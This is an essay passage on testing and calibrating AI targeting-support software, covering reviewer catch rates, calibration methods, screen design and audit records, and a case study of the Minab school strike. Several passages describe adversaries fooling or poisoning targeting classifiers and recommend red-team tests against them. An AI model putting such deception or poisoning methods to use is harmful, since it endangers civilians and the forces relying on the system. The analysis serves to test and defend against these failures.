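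Measuring the reviewers' catch rate takes more work. To estimate it to within about 10 percentage points, a force needs to test reviewers on roughly 100 wrong nominations. If one nomination in ten is wrong, they have to review about 1,000, which would take ten reviewers two days at ten minutes per nomination. A batch in which half the nominations are wrong would be quicker, but it would probably overstate the catch rate, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The trial should also reproduce normal working conditions, including the night shift and pressure from an officer who wants more targets. Forces should not plant false targets in a live queue unless something reliably removes them before a strike.

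The UK Ministry of Defence requires developers to involve users in testing, including after retraining. The ministry's suppliers need evidence about the whole system as well as scores for the model, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the supplier guidance.

Forces should also keep testing analysts without the software. If analysts lose the habit of reading images for themselves, a catch rate measured in the first year may be too high by the third. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a section of the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills.

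### Deception and out-of-date records

Sample-size calculations assume that test cases resemble those in use. An enemy who knows about the software will try to make them differ. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software takes it for a military transport vehicle. Adversaries can also hide real launchers, tamper with the data from which the software learns, or break into the system. Three hundred correct answers on ordinary images don't show that the software can withstand these methods, because the enemy needs to find only one trick that works and can then repeat it.

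Forces therefore need a different sort of test, in which a team tries to fool the software with the materials and knowledge a real enemy might have. The important result is how little the team needs to succeed. If a tarpaulin and some paint are enough, the force should expect the enemy to work this out too. The British directive requires an analysis of misleading inputs and poisoned data but doesn't specify how hard the test team should try to fool the software.

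Even without enemy interference, software may classify a building correctly from its file and still be wrong, because the file describes what stood there five years ago. Tests on clean, current data will miss this error. A better test is to give the software old records of sites whose use is known to have changed, and count how often it proposes one without a warning. If it warns about all of 59 such sites, the force can say with 95 per cent confidence that the software overlooks fewer than 5 per cent of similar cases.

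The software needs the age of the information behind each entry. The date when a clerk last saved an entry is no use if it relies on a much older photograph. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a record of data's provenance from collection until the AI receives it. This would let a force trace an address back to the day someone last looked at the building.

### Updates and monitoring

Retraining a model to recognise new vehicles can make it worse at recognising old ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The British directive therefore requires testers to check both old and new behaviour after every update. Software can repeat the tests on stored images overnight. Trials with reviewers cost more, and a force might reasonably repeat them only when an update changes what reviewers see or which mistakes reach them. Until the tests are done, the force can keep using the previous version.

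Performance can also change without any change to the software, because conditions where it is used change. Suppose a force's tests found that 10 per cent of nominations were wrong. Every day, before any strike, a separate team thoroughly investigates 20 nominations picked at random, and expects to find two mistakes. If bombing has displaced families and raised the share of wrong nominations to 30 per cent, the team will find about six. At the old rate, it would find six or more by chance on only about one day in 90. A rise to 15 per cent would take around two weeks to detect.

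The audit has to be separate from the strike reports, because a force that counts everyone it kills as a fighter will never discover a mistake from those reports. Forces also have to act on what the audit finds. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the British directive tells forces to stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

Testers should be suspicious of a run of perfect results. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, by Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, advises that testers who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

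### What British and American rules require

The British directive covers decision-support AI. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images and software that develops courses of action. It distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and most of the central tests are compulsory. It also forbids the ministry to adopt a system if the difficulty of proving it sound creates too much risk.

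But the cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Staff who cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk. The directive is therefore not proof of what British forces do. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, has said that some safety risks from AI are hard to quantify and that it can't yet lay down fixed rules for resolving them without safeguards in the surrounding system.

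The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires reviews of autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but it was not written for software that proposes targets to a planner. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to issue guidelines for AI that supports or "materially" influences decisions on force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

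The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June 2026, is more specific about testing. Liang reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries". Systems would have to record target selection data and logic, and the department would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That record could be especially valuable because a near miss shows the same fault as a disaster without anyone being killed. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the version also contains a measure from Senator Mark Kelly on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

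But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. With a third of its budget, the office would struggle to do its existing work, let alone test learning software against a resourceful enemy after every update. A law from the previous year offers some help, since its section 1533 provides for a team to assess AI models across the department, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

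Neither draft had become law by 6 October 2026, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both committees. On 5 June, President Trump had directed the Pentagon by memorandum to rewrite Directive 3000.09 itself. The new text could be stricter or looser than Congress wants, but the department's promises to remove "bureaucratic barriers" suggest it will be looser.

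### The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the UN talks

The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes at length, recommends that military, medical, technical and environmental experts take part alongside lawyers, that a weapon be reviewed again when someone modifies it, and that conditions of use go into the rules of engagement. These recommendations also work well for software, though the guide was probably not written with products that change every month in mind.

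Before the informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch went further and asked states for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until safeguards such as reliability, explainability and meaningful human control are in place. Human Rights Watch also proposed a process for developing common good practice on testing, legal reviews, audits and reviews after attacks.

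A moratorium would immediately stop the use of untested software, which no testing standard can do. But it would also stop forces from using software shown to make fewer mistakes than their analysts, and its conditions are so broad that states might argue for years about whether anyone had met them. The proposal for common practice is more promising because states could agree on how to report a false positive rate without agreeing on a definition of AI or revealing their targets. Any such standard would be voluntary, since the Geneva exchanges were discussions rather than treaty negotiations.

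### What the supplier can do and what the force must do

A supplier knows things about its software that the buyer can't easily find out, so a force can demand a description of the training data, error rates under different conditions, a list of known weaknesses and notice of every update. It can also require access to the model for its own testers and the right to keep an old version running. Without such contract terms, a force may find during a war that it isn't allowed to inspect its own targeting system. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its teams to require evidence of competence from suppliers and to have them justify their confidence in any third-party software they use. It also recommends that contracts specify who owns the data, models and tests.

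Forces cannot leave all of this work to suppliers or other states. The ICRC guide says that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review and "cannot simply rely" on the seller's view of the weapon's legality, or on another state's. The United Kingdom follows this even for equipment that allies already use. A supplier wants to make a sale, and it usually doesn't know in which district the force will use the software, what threshold officers will set, how old the force's records are or how tired its reviewers will be. The force has to test all of these itself, with its own people and secret data.

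American procurement policy makes testing by the armed forces more important. Liang reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. If suppliers may no longer rule out uses for which they consider a model unfit, the department has to identify those uses itself. It can't treat a targeting use as lawful just because the contract permits it, since the lawfulness of an attack may depend on the model's reliability.

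### Is full testing possible in wartime?

Armed forces can object that they don't have time in a war to run 3,588 test cases. The enemy changes its vehicles and tactics, nobody can visit a building behind the front to check what it is, and the software is out of date by the time a trial is complete. People can die because of the delay if the tool would have found launchers that are firing on a city. Retired Air Force general Bill Bender, who supports oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities, and that the challenge will be to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

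Testing cannot cover every condition, even in peacetime, but a force can limit its use of the software to the conditions it has tested. If analysts need two hours to establish the truth about each test case, a team of 25 can prepare 299 cases in three working days. That may be enough to approve the software for one kind of target in one kind of weather. Preparing cases for all 12 combinations of target and weather would take 36 working days, and the force can add combinations one at a time during the war. Britain's Project ASGARD went from contract to field exercise in about four months, which shows that an army can arrange a trial quickly when it wants the result.

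Human Rights Watch insists that forces must not use the battlefield as a substitute for testing, and that withdrawing a bad system later is not enough. Forces can respect this and still learn from real conditions by running new software in the background, where it receives live data and proposes targets but nobody attacks based on its proposals. Analysts choose targets as before, and testers compare the two lists. This takes some staff time, and forces forgo attacks on targets that only the software found, though analysts can still investigate those by other means.

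The hardest case is a force under attack whose ordinary methods are poor. The British directive allows the argument that the AI's risk is no greater than that of the people or technology it replaces, which seems the right comparison. A force that has measured neither risk can't make that argument, however urgent its position. But it may need only a few dozen cases to learn, for example, that its tired analysts are wrong one time in four and that the software is clearly better at finding rocket launchers in open fields. It could then use the software to find those launchers that week, but it would still have no evidence that the software works on houses.

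## What should the system report about its own uncertainty?

Testing can establish how often software is wrong on average, but a commander has to decide about one house or one man. Often the only indication of uncertainty she sees is a score. If the screen shows 0.9 beside a nomination, most people will read it as a 90 per cent chance that the nomination is right.

A classifier's score of 0.9 often doesn't mean a 90% chance that a man is a fighter. The score mainly ranks candidates. A man who scores 0.9 resembles the fighters in the training data more closely than a man who scores 0.7. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the score alone can't be a probability. To convert scores into probabilities, someone has to compare them with whether the people scored were actually fighters.

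Suppose investigators check 200 nominations with a score of 0.9 and find that 150, or 75 per cent, were right. A commander who takes 0.9 to mean a 90 per cent chance of being right expects 20 civilians among those 200 people, when there are 50.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measure it by sorting answers into bands of stated confidence. They compare the average confidence in each band with its accuracy, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

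ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Say the investigators also look at 300 nominations with a score of 0.8, of which 200 were right, and 500 with a score of 0.5, of which 250 were right. The gaps are 15, 13.3 and 0 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 7 points. This average doesn't show that the gap is largest for the nominations a commander is most likely to approve. She needs the gap for each score band and the number of cases behind it, since 15 right out of 20 is much weaker evidence than 150 out of 200.

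A calibrated system can still fail to show a commander which nominations to doubt. If 150 of 200 nominations are right and the other 50 are civilians, software that labels every one "75 per cent" is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to doubt one more than another. Software that correctly gave half of them 95 per cent and the other half 55 per cent would be far better, because 45 of the 50 civilians would be in the lower-confidence half. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence "metacognitive sensitivity", and shows that an AI with more of it can help people make better decisions.

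### When conditions change

A score calibrated in one district can be wrong in the next, because a larger share of nominations are wrong where fighters are rarer. Suppose that 3 per cent of adults are fighters in the district where a force tested its software, and that a person who scores 0.9 there has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, or odds of nine to one. If only 1 per cent of adults are fighters in the next district, the odds for the same score fall to roughly three to one, or 75 per cent, but the screen still shows 0.9.

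### Correcting the figure

The simplest remedy is recalibration on held-out data, which are cases that developers did not use to train the software and for which the force has established the correct answer. Testers run the software on these cases and calculate how often it was right in each band of scores. They then replace each score with the frequency for its band, so that 0.9 appears on the screen as 75 per cent if the software was right that often, and check the new figures on another set of cases.

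If there are too few cases for separate bands, testers can fit a curve instead. A common method, temperature scaling, adjusts every score with a single number. In the example above that number is 2, which means taking the square root of the odds. Nine to one becomes three to one (75 per cent), four to one becomes two to one (67 per cent), and even odds stay even.

The held-out cases have to resemble those the system will meet in use. A score of 0.5 that was accurate in the first district should fall to about 25 per cent in the district with few fighters, but a temperature of 2 would leave it at 50 per cent. A force may also be tempted to use cases that are easy to verify, such as men it captured with weapons, and the software is probably better at those than at the doubtful ones.

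Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a force wants the list to include the correct answer at least nine times in ten, and has confirmed the use of 99 buildings. For each building, testers record the confidence the software gave the correct label. They take the tenth lowest of the 99 figures, say 0.3. For a new building, the software then lists every label that gets at least 0.3. If "depot" gets 0.5, "school" 0.35 and "clinic" 0.15, the list is "depot or school".

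This works with any classifier, provided the new buildings are like the 99. But the nine-in-ten target is an average over all buildings. If schools make up 5 per cent of buildings, the software could leave "school" off the list for every real school and still meet the target. A force should therefore work out separate cut-offs for schools, hospitals and homes, using confirmed examples of each.

In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with lists produced by conformal prediction than with fixed-length lists that included the truth equally often. It is less clear how best to use these lists, a question that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls "underdefined". For targeting, the law supplies part of the answer, because a planner who sees "school" on the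 list has a specific doubt to resolve before anyone attacks.

Software can also be set to give no answer when its confidence score is too low. Testers decide what error rate they will accept, find the score above which the software's answers on held-out test cases meet it, and have the software return "not known" below that score. The force then has to make sure that nobody misreads this result, because a hurried planner who asks whether a family lives beside a target may take "not known" to mean that nobody does.

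### Confidence figures from language models

A planner who uses a language model to summarise intelligence can ask it how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the answer is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. Such a model also does not decline to answer by default. Even where its self-assessment is informative, that assessment becomes less reliable when conditions change.

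Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88 per cent, but they were right 79 per cent of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models had to estimate a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34.2 per cent, while the true chance of being right was 9.6 per cent. When the estimate only had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5 per cent when the true chance was 92 per cent. This pattern is a problem for targeting because a commander most needs a warning in the hard cases.

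The five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had confidence levels that matched their scores much more closely. Across the life-expectancy questions, their average confidence was 53.5 per cent and their average score 54.2. For the six ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5 and 52.8.

Today's models may well be better still. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect, and steering the output to match that information reduced the error in their stated confidence.

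Model size matters, though, and a force that wants to run a model on a laptop near the front may have to choose a small one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. Michael and colleagues used trivia, exam questions and life tables, so their results may not carry over to intercepted calls. A force needs to calibrate a language model's stated confidence as it would any other score.

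### Doubt about the inputs

These methods address uncertainty about the classification, which is how likely the building is to be a depot given this file. They do not cover the possibility that the file itself is wrong. Suppose the software correctly gives a 97 per cent chance that a photograph shows an arms depot, but the photograph is four years old and one in five such sites has been converted to civilian use in that time. The chance that the building is a depot today is then 0.97 × 0.8, or about 78 per cent.

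Engineers make a related distinction between noise in the data and uncertainty in the model. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of noise by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measuring how much the prediction varied. This is a good way to check whether a small error in a building's record would change the prediction, but it can't reveal that the whole record is out of date, because all 100 copies would be based on the same outdated information.

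In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. In *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), a doctoral thesis on AI and targeting, Afina recounts that the hospital's coordinates were on the US list of sites not to attack, but the aircraft could not access the list. Its crew sent the exact coordinates to Bagram airbase, where staff had the list but did not check it. A warning that read "protected sites not yet checked" might have helped, whereas a confidence score for the building would not have.

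The two kinds of doubt also call for different action. A second analyst may be able to resolve doubt about what a photograph shows, but finding out whether the scene has changed since then requires a new photograph. If the screen combines both doubts into a single confidence figure, such as 78 per cent, the planner can't tell whether she needs another analyst or another photograph.

### What should be on the screen?

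A useful report gives the planner information they can act on. The table shows a hypothetical report for a house that software has flagged as an arms store.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Record of similar nominations | Of 200 in this province, 150 were right |
| Age and source of each key item | Satellite image, 14 months old; informant, 9 days; phone record, 3 weeks |
| Conflicts between sources | The informant reports rockets; a public map shows a bakery |
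| Lists not yet checked | Register of schools and clinics |
| Conditions outside the tested range | No tests on buildings with shared courtyards |
| Likeliest innocent explanation | Lorries come before dawn to collect bread |
| Check that would settle it | Drone pass at 5 a.m. to see what the lorries load |

The innocent explanation is probably the entry that planners need most. Evidence supports an attack only if it fits an arms store better than it fits the innocent explanation. If eight in ten arms stores and eight in ten bakeries have lorries outside before dawn, seeing lorries doesn't change the odds that a building is an arms store rather than a bakery.

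Afina mentions that Skynet, an American programme, mistook a journalist for an al-Qaeda courier because of patterns in phone metadata. A reporter who covers militants may well travel and make calls much as a courier does. An analyst who was shown that the suspect might be a reporter could have looked for published articles.

A language model could draft such explanations, but it might invent them, so each should point to an item in the file that the planner can open.

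A full report takes time to read. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends compact displays for simple situations with little uncertainty, and more context where uncertainty and complexity are high. Showing the whole table is reasonable for a planned attack on a house. When a launcher is about to fire, the planner may have time to read only the weakest point in the case, such as "position 11 minutes old". Forces also have to use warnings sparingly, because reviewers will soon ignore one that appears beside every nomination.

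### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

Showing people an AI's uncertainty sometimes improves their decisions, but the gains are often small. Marusich and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, asked 445 people to make predictions such as whether a student would pass a class. Those who saw a calibrated uncertainty figure beside the AI's prediction were slightly more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). In a second experiment with 600 people, the style of display made no difference. The researchers used the true answers to produce good uncertainty figures, which a force can't do for a new target, so the gain in practice may be even smaller.

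The effect also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right six times in ten. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5 per cent, and those who also saw its probabilities scored 47.0. Those who saw an explanation written by the AI scored 72.5.

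AI explanations did not improve people's accuracy on visual puzzles. In a test with 27 people, accuracy was 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after they also saw an explanation, but their confidence rose. In a larger test with similar puzzles, people who read the AI's explanations corrected 16 per cent of its errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38 per cent, though with 20 people in each group the difference may be due to chance.

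One plausible reason for the contrast is that people can check each step of an explanation against the text of a logic question, while a paragraph about a pattern of shapes is much harder to check. If so, explanations will help a targeting reviewer mainly when she can open the evidence behind them. Even then she may miss errors, since people given explanations on the logic questions still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

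Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its two leading options were far apart and people had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when people saw the probabilities and decided everything. A force shouldn't take this as a reason to skip review of clear-cut nominations, because an out-of-date record can lead the system to strongly favour a wrong answer.

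In other experiments, displays changed how people felt, or what they accepted, without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice but didn't improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedged wording led people to accept less of the advice, but didn't make them more accurate either.

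In a news-labelling task in *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people's confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale after they saw the AI's view, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI's labels disagreed completely with the reference labels, people's agreement with the reference labels fell from 26 to 18 per cent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations had no effect on people's confidence, but a high certainty figure from the AI increased it.

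Officers seem to pay attention to a plain statement about testing. In the aircraft experiment at West Point, Kahn and colleagues described some advisers, human and AI, as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time for advisers described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent for the others, while the public barely distinguished between them (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Both kinds of advice were right only by chance, so the cadets gained nothing from heeding the label. A force that puts "tested" on a screen should expect its officers to act on it, and should make sure it is true for the target in question.

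### Do the figures help the commander's judgement or displace it?

The system should report its uncertainty because a commander can't apply the legal presumption of civilian status to doubts she doesn't know about. If the screen shows 90 per cent confidence when the true figure is 75 per cent, she may approve an attack she would otherwise have rejected. Much of the useful information is also easy to provide. When a database already holds the date of a photograph, for example, a force can hardly claim that displaying it is infeasible.

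In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support AI may reduce assessments of proportionality to numerical computation and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning they require. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which American commanders needed a superior's approval. The number had no bearing on whether an attack was lawful, but a commander whose limit is ten may come to think of nine deaths as acceptable.

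Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, also warns that models and scores can create "illusions of control and objectivity". One reason is that the data may be incomplete. If people reach food and medicine by informal routes that no database records, a model of the harm from bombing a road will omit those routes, however precise its output looks.

This criticism is most convincing where there is no fact for the figure to match. No investigation could show that a given number of deaths is "excessive" 75 per cent of the time. But investigators can check whether a house was an arms store, and count how often the software got it right. If the figure were taken off the screen, the software would still use a threshold to choose its nominations, and the commander would know less about it.

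Some of Dorsey's worry does apply to verification. A force could easily turn the figure into a rule, such as "attack anything above 80 per cent", and stop looking at the particular house. Afina thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to set one percentage for all systems, because the risks vary so much with the use, but she adds that states don't get a "free pass" to decide how accurate their systems should be. Wording the figure as "of 200 similar nominations, 50 were wrong" may help a little, because it makes clear that the figure describes a group and prompts people to ask whether this house is one of the 50.

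### Accuracy against explainability

Afina notes the claim that more accurate software is harder to explain, but does not take a position on it. If the claim is true, an armed force may have to choose between accuracy and explainability.

Suppose system A is wrong in 5 per cent of its target nominations but gives no reasons, and system B is wrong in 8 per cent but shows its evidence. Out of 1,000 nominations, A produces 50 mistakes and B produces 80. If reviewers catch 20 per cent of A's mistakes and 60 per cent of B's, 40 remain with A and 32 with B, so B is safer despite being less accurate. If the evidence raises the catch rate only to 30 per cent, 56 remain with B and the force should choose A. It should also choose A when there is no time for review. The force therefore needs to measure the catch rate for each system before choosing between them.

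Another reason to want explanations is that the law requires an attacker to be able to justify certain judgements. In the ICRC's view, a civilian loses protection by directly taking part in hostilities only if the act reaches a certain threshold of harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. A score of 0.9 alone doesn't show that a person's conduct met any of these conditions. Afina proposes that the interface show users the main factors behind a result, such as a weapon or a symbol on clothing, with video or similar evidence to support them, and let users look them up again later.

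The video may be more useful to a reviewer than the list of factors, because software can display a reason that had little to do with its result, and she can't easily tell when it has. If the recording shows a man firing a rifle at troops, she can rely on that however the software reached its result. Afina accepts that when a system is so opaque that the risk of unlawful attacks is too high, the only lawful course may be not to use it.

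### Records for an inquiry

After a mistaken strike, investigators have to reconstruct what information the commander had. Geairon writes that a later legal assessment depends on tracing how people interpreted and weighed that information. Afina draws on guidelines by Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons, under which an effective investigation must be able to show whether there was a violation, or to identify the individual and systemic causes of the incident.

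For each nomination, a force should keep a copy of the screen as the commander saw it. Running the software again later is a poor substitute, since someone may have updated the model or corrected the database, and a language model can give a different answer to the same question. The record should also include:

- the software version and the threshold in force that day
- the inputs, with the date when someone last observed each fact
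- any warnings, and who dismissed them
- the reviewer's own answer, if she gave one before seeing the software's
- further checks that the system or an analyst suggested, and why nobody made them
- the commander's reason for approving or rejecting the target

The archive should also include rejected nominations. Without them, investigators can't tell whether a reviewer ever rejected one, and testers lack many of the cases they need to recalculate the figure on the screen.

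Software can save nearly all of this automatically. Staff would only have to record the reasons, which at 30 seconds each would take 80 minutes for 160 decisions a day. Secrecy can justify limiting who may read the records, but not failing to keep them. The unit that carried out the strike should not be able to edit them.

Some commanders will dislike having their decisions on file, and a few may avoid asking for checks they might later have to explain. But a good record can also protect them. If the screen gave last week's date for a four-year-old photograph, a saved copy of the screen would show that the commander had reason to trust the date, and the inquiry could turn to the people who maintained the database.

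## What does the Minab school strike show about which checks were feasible?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the southern province of Hormozgan, during morning lessons. The most likely cause is an intelligence record about ten years out of date. The school stood on a fixed site that planners could have examined without time pressure, so lack of time is a weak excuse for any check they missed.

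### From naval base to school

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy. Joseph Orenstein, in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. In those years a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Someone also marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years. The IRGC kept using the rest of the block, which remained a lawful target.

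The US Defense Intelligence Agency's files still listed the building as part of the base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement from March 2026, relays a New York Times report on a preliminary US military inquiry. According to that report, Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from outdated data that the agency had given them. If the agency's rules required a review every three to five years, as its former analyst said, someone should have reviewed this record at least once, and probably twice, after the school opened.

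### The strike and the toll

The fullest outside investigation is by the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022. It published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September 2026. According to the summary in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the investigators counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base, and found that two munitions had struck the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved. Orenstein describes three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils.

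Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. The direct hits on the centre of the building make a stray missile very unlikely. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

The mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, adds that 123 of the dead were children, fifteen of them six years old. Some summaries of the UN report give at least 156, also the figure Minab's prosecutor gave. Earlier reports gave higher death tolls. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites an Iranian figure of 168, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at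 least 175 people had died.

Satellite images, video and missile fragments support most of this story, and little of it is now in serious dispute. The explanation for the strike has weaker support because it comes from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October. The closest to an official admission came on 19 May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

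The UN mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. This detail does not appear in the accounts that attribute the strike to an outdated database. The two explanations can both be true, since planners may have had recent intelligence about the commander but an old file on the building. In that case, only the commander's location was time-sensitive, and planners could have found out what the building was weeks earlier.

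### Did people or software make the mistake?

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault. His sources, most of them unnamed, were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, on a list the United States had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets. In this account, analysts had failed to notice the changes in the images, and had either missed public information about the school or never added it to the database.

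Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to software. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account, in which officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry described a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target.

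These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Semafor's sources were mostly explaining where the error came from, and Bloomberg's were also explaining why it went uncorrected until the strike. A system that recommends a target from a wrong record passes on a human mistake. Orenstein notes that officials thought an AI error unlikely, but worries that Maven may have given the old label a "false aura of analytical confidence". Bloomberg's sources apparently knew the inquiry's findings, which gives their version more weight, though nobody can check it against the document.

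David Petraeus, the retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that doesn't show how much the person relied on Maven.

Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts. A test in November gives some reason to doubt this. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes simulations that Vals, which evaluates AI models, ran with Claude Opus 5.5. The model classed a primary school in Iran as a military target in about seven trials out of ten. This result is poor evidence about what Maven did in February, and a program built to compare images might do much better than a language model. But the result makes it hard to assume that adding a capable model to the process would have saved the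 school.

Heavy reliance on Maven was probably one of the causes. It may not have been a necessary one, since planners with the same database and a paper map could have attacked the same building. American officers made a similar mistake in Belgrade in 1999 without using machine learning.

### Would a recent image have been enough?

The rule against hindsight means a check must be justifiable to someone who does not know that one of the buildings on the list is a school.

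Suppose the first day's list had 1,250 fixed targets, about the daily average in the press reports mentioned earlier, and that comparing each record with a recent satellite image took two hours. This would take 2,500 hours, or a little over six working days for 50 analysts. Suppose also that one target in a hundred had become civilian since its last review, that a strike on such a target would kill ten people on average, and that the comparison would reveal eight in ten of these cases. The check would save about 100 lives, with 25 hours of work for each. It would be feasible under either reading of "feasible", unless the force could not wait a week or find the analysts.

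The United States had years to prepare its target list and chose the day to use it. Orenstein also points out that the site was a fixed installation in an area American intelligence could observe freely. He finds it hard to reconcile relying on years-old data with a duty to do "everything feasible".

A single new image might not have been enough, however. A sports field could belong to a barracks or a school, and blue and pink walls are hard to see from directly above. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared new images with old ones. The new fence and separate entrances stand out mainly in that comparison. An image taken on a weekday morning, with children in the yard, would have been even better.

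The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026), drawing on CNN reporting, states that analysts were unable to update all of the information before the strikes began. This is the planners' best defence, and it may be true of the whole database. But they only had to update the entries they were about to use, and they could have left out any building they hadn't reached. The UN mission counted seven detonations, two of them at the school, which apparently left five for the base. Postponing the strike on one building would have made little difference to the attack, unless they thought the commander was in it.

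### Searching for the school by name and place

An internet search would have taken minutes. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school even in a scan of Iranian business listings, and Orenstein says that open-source maps showed it too.

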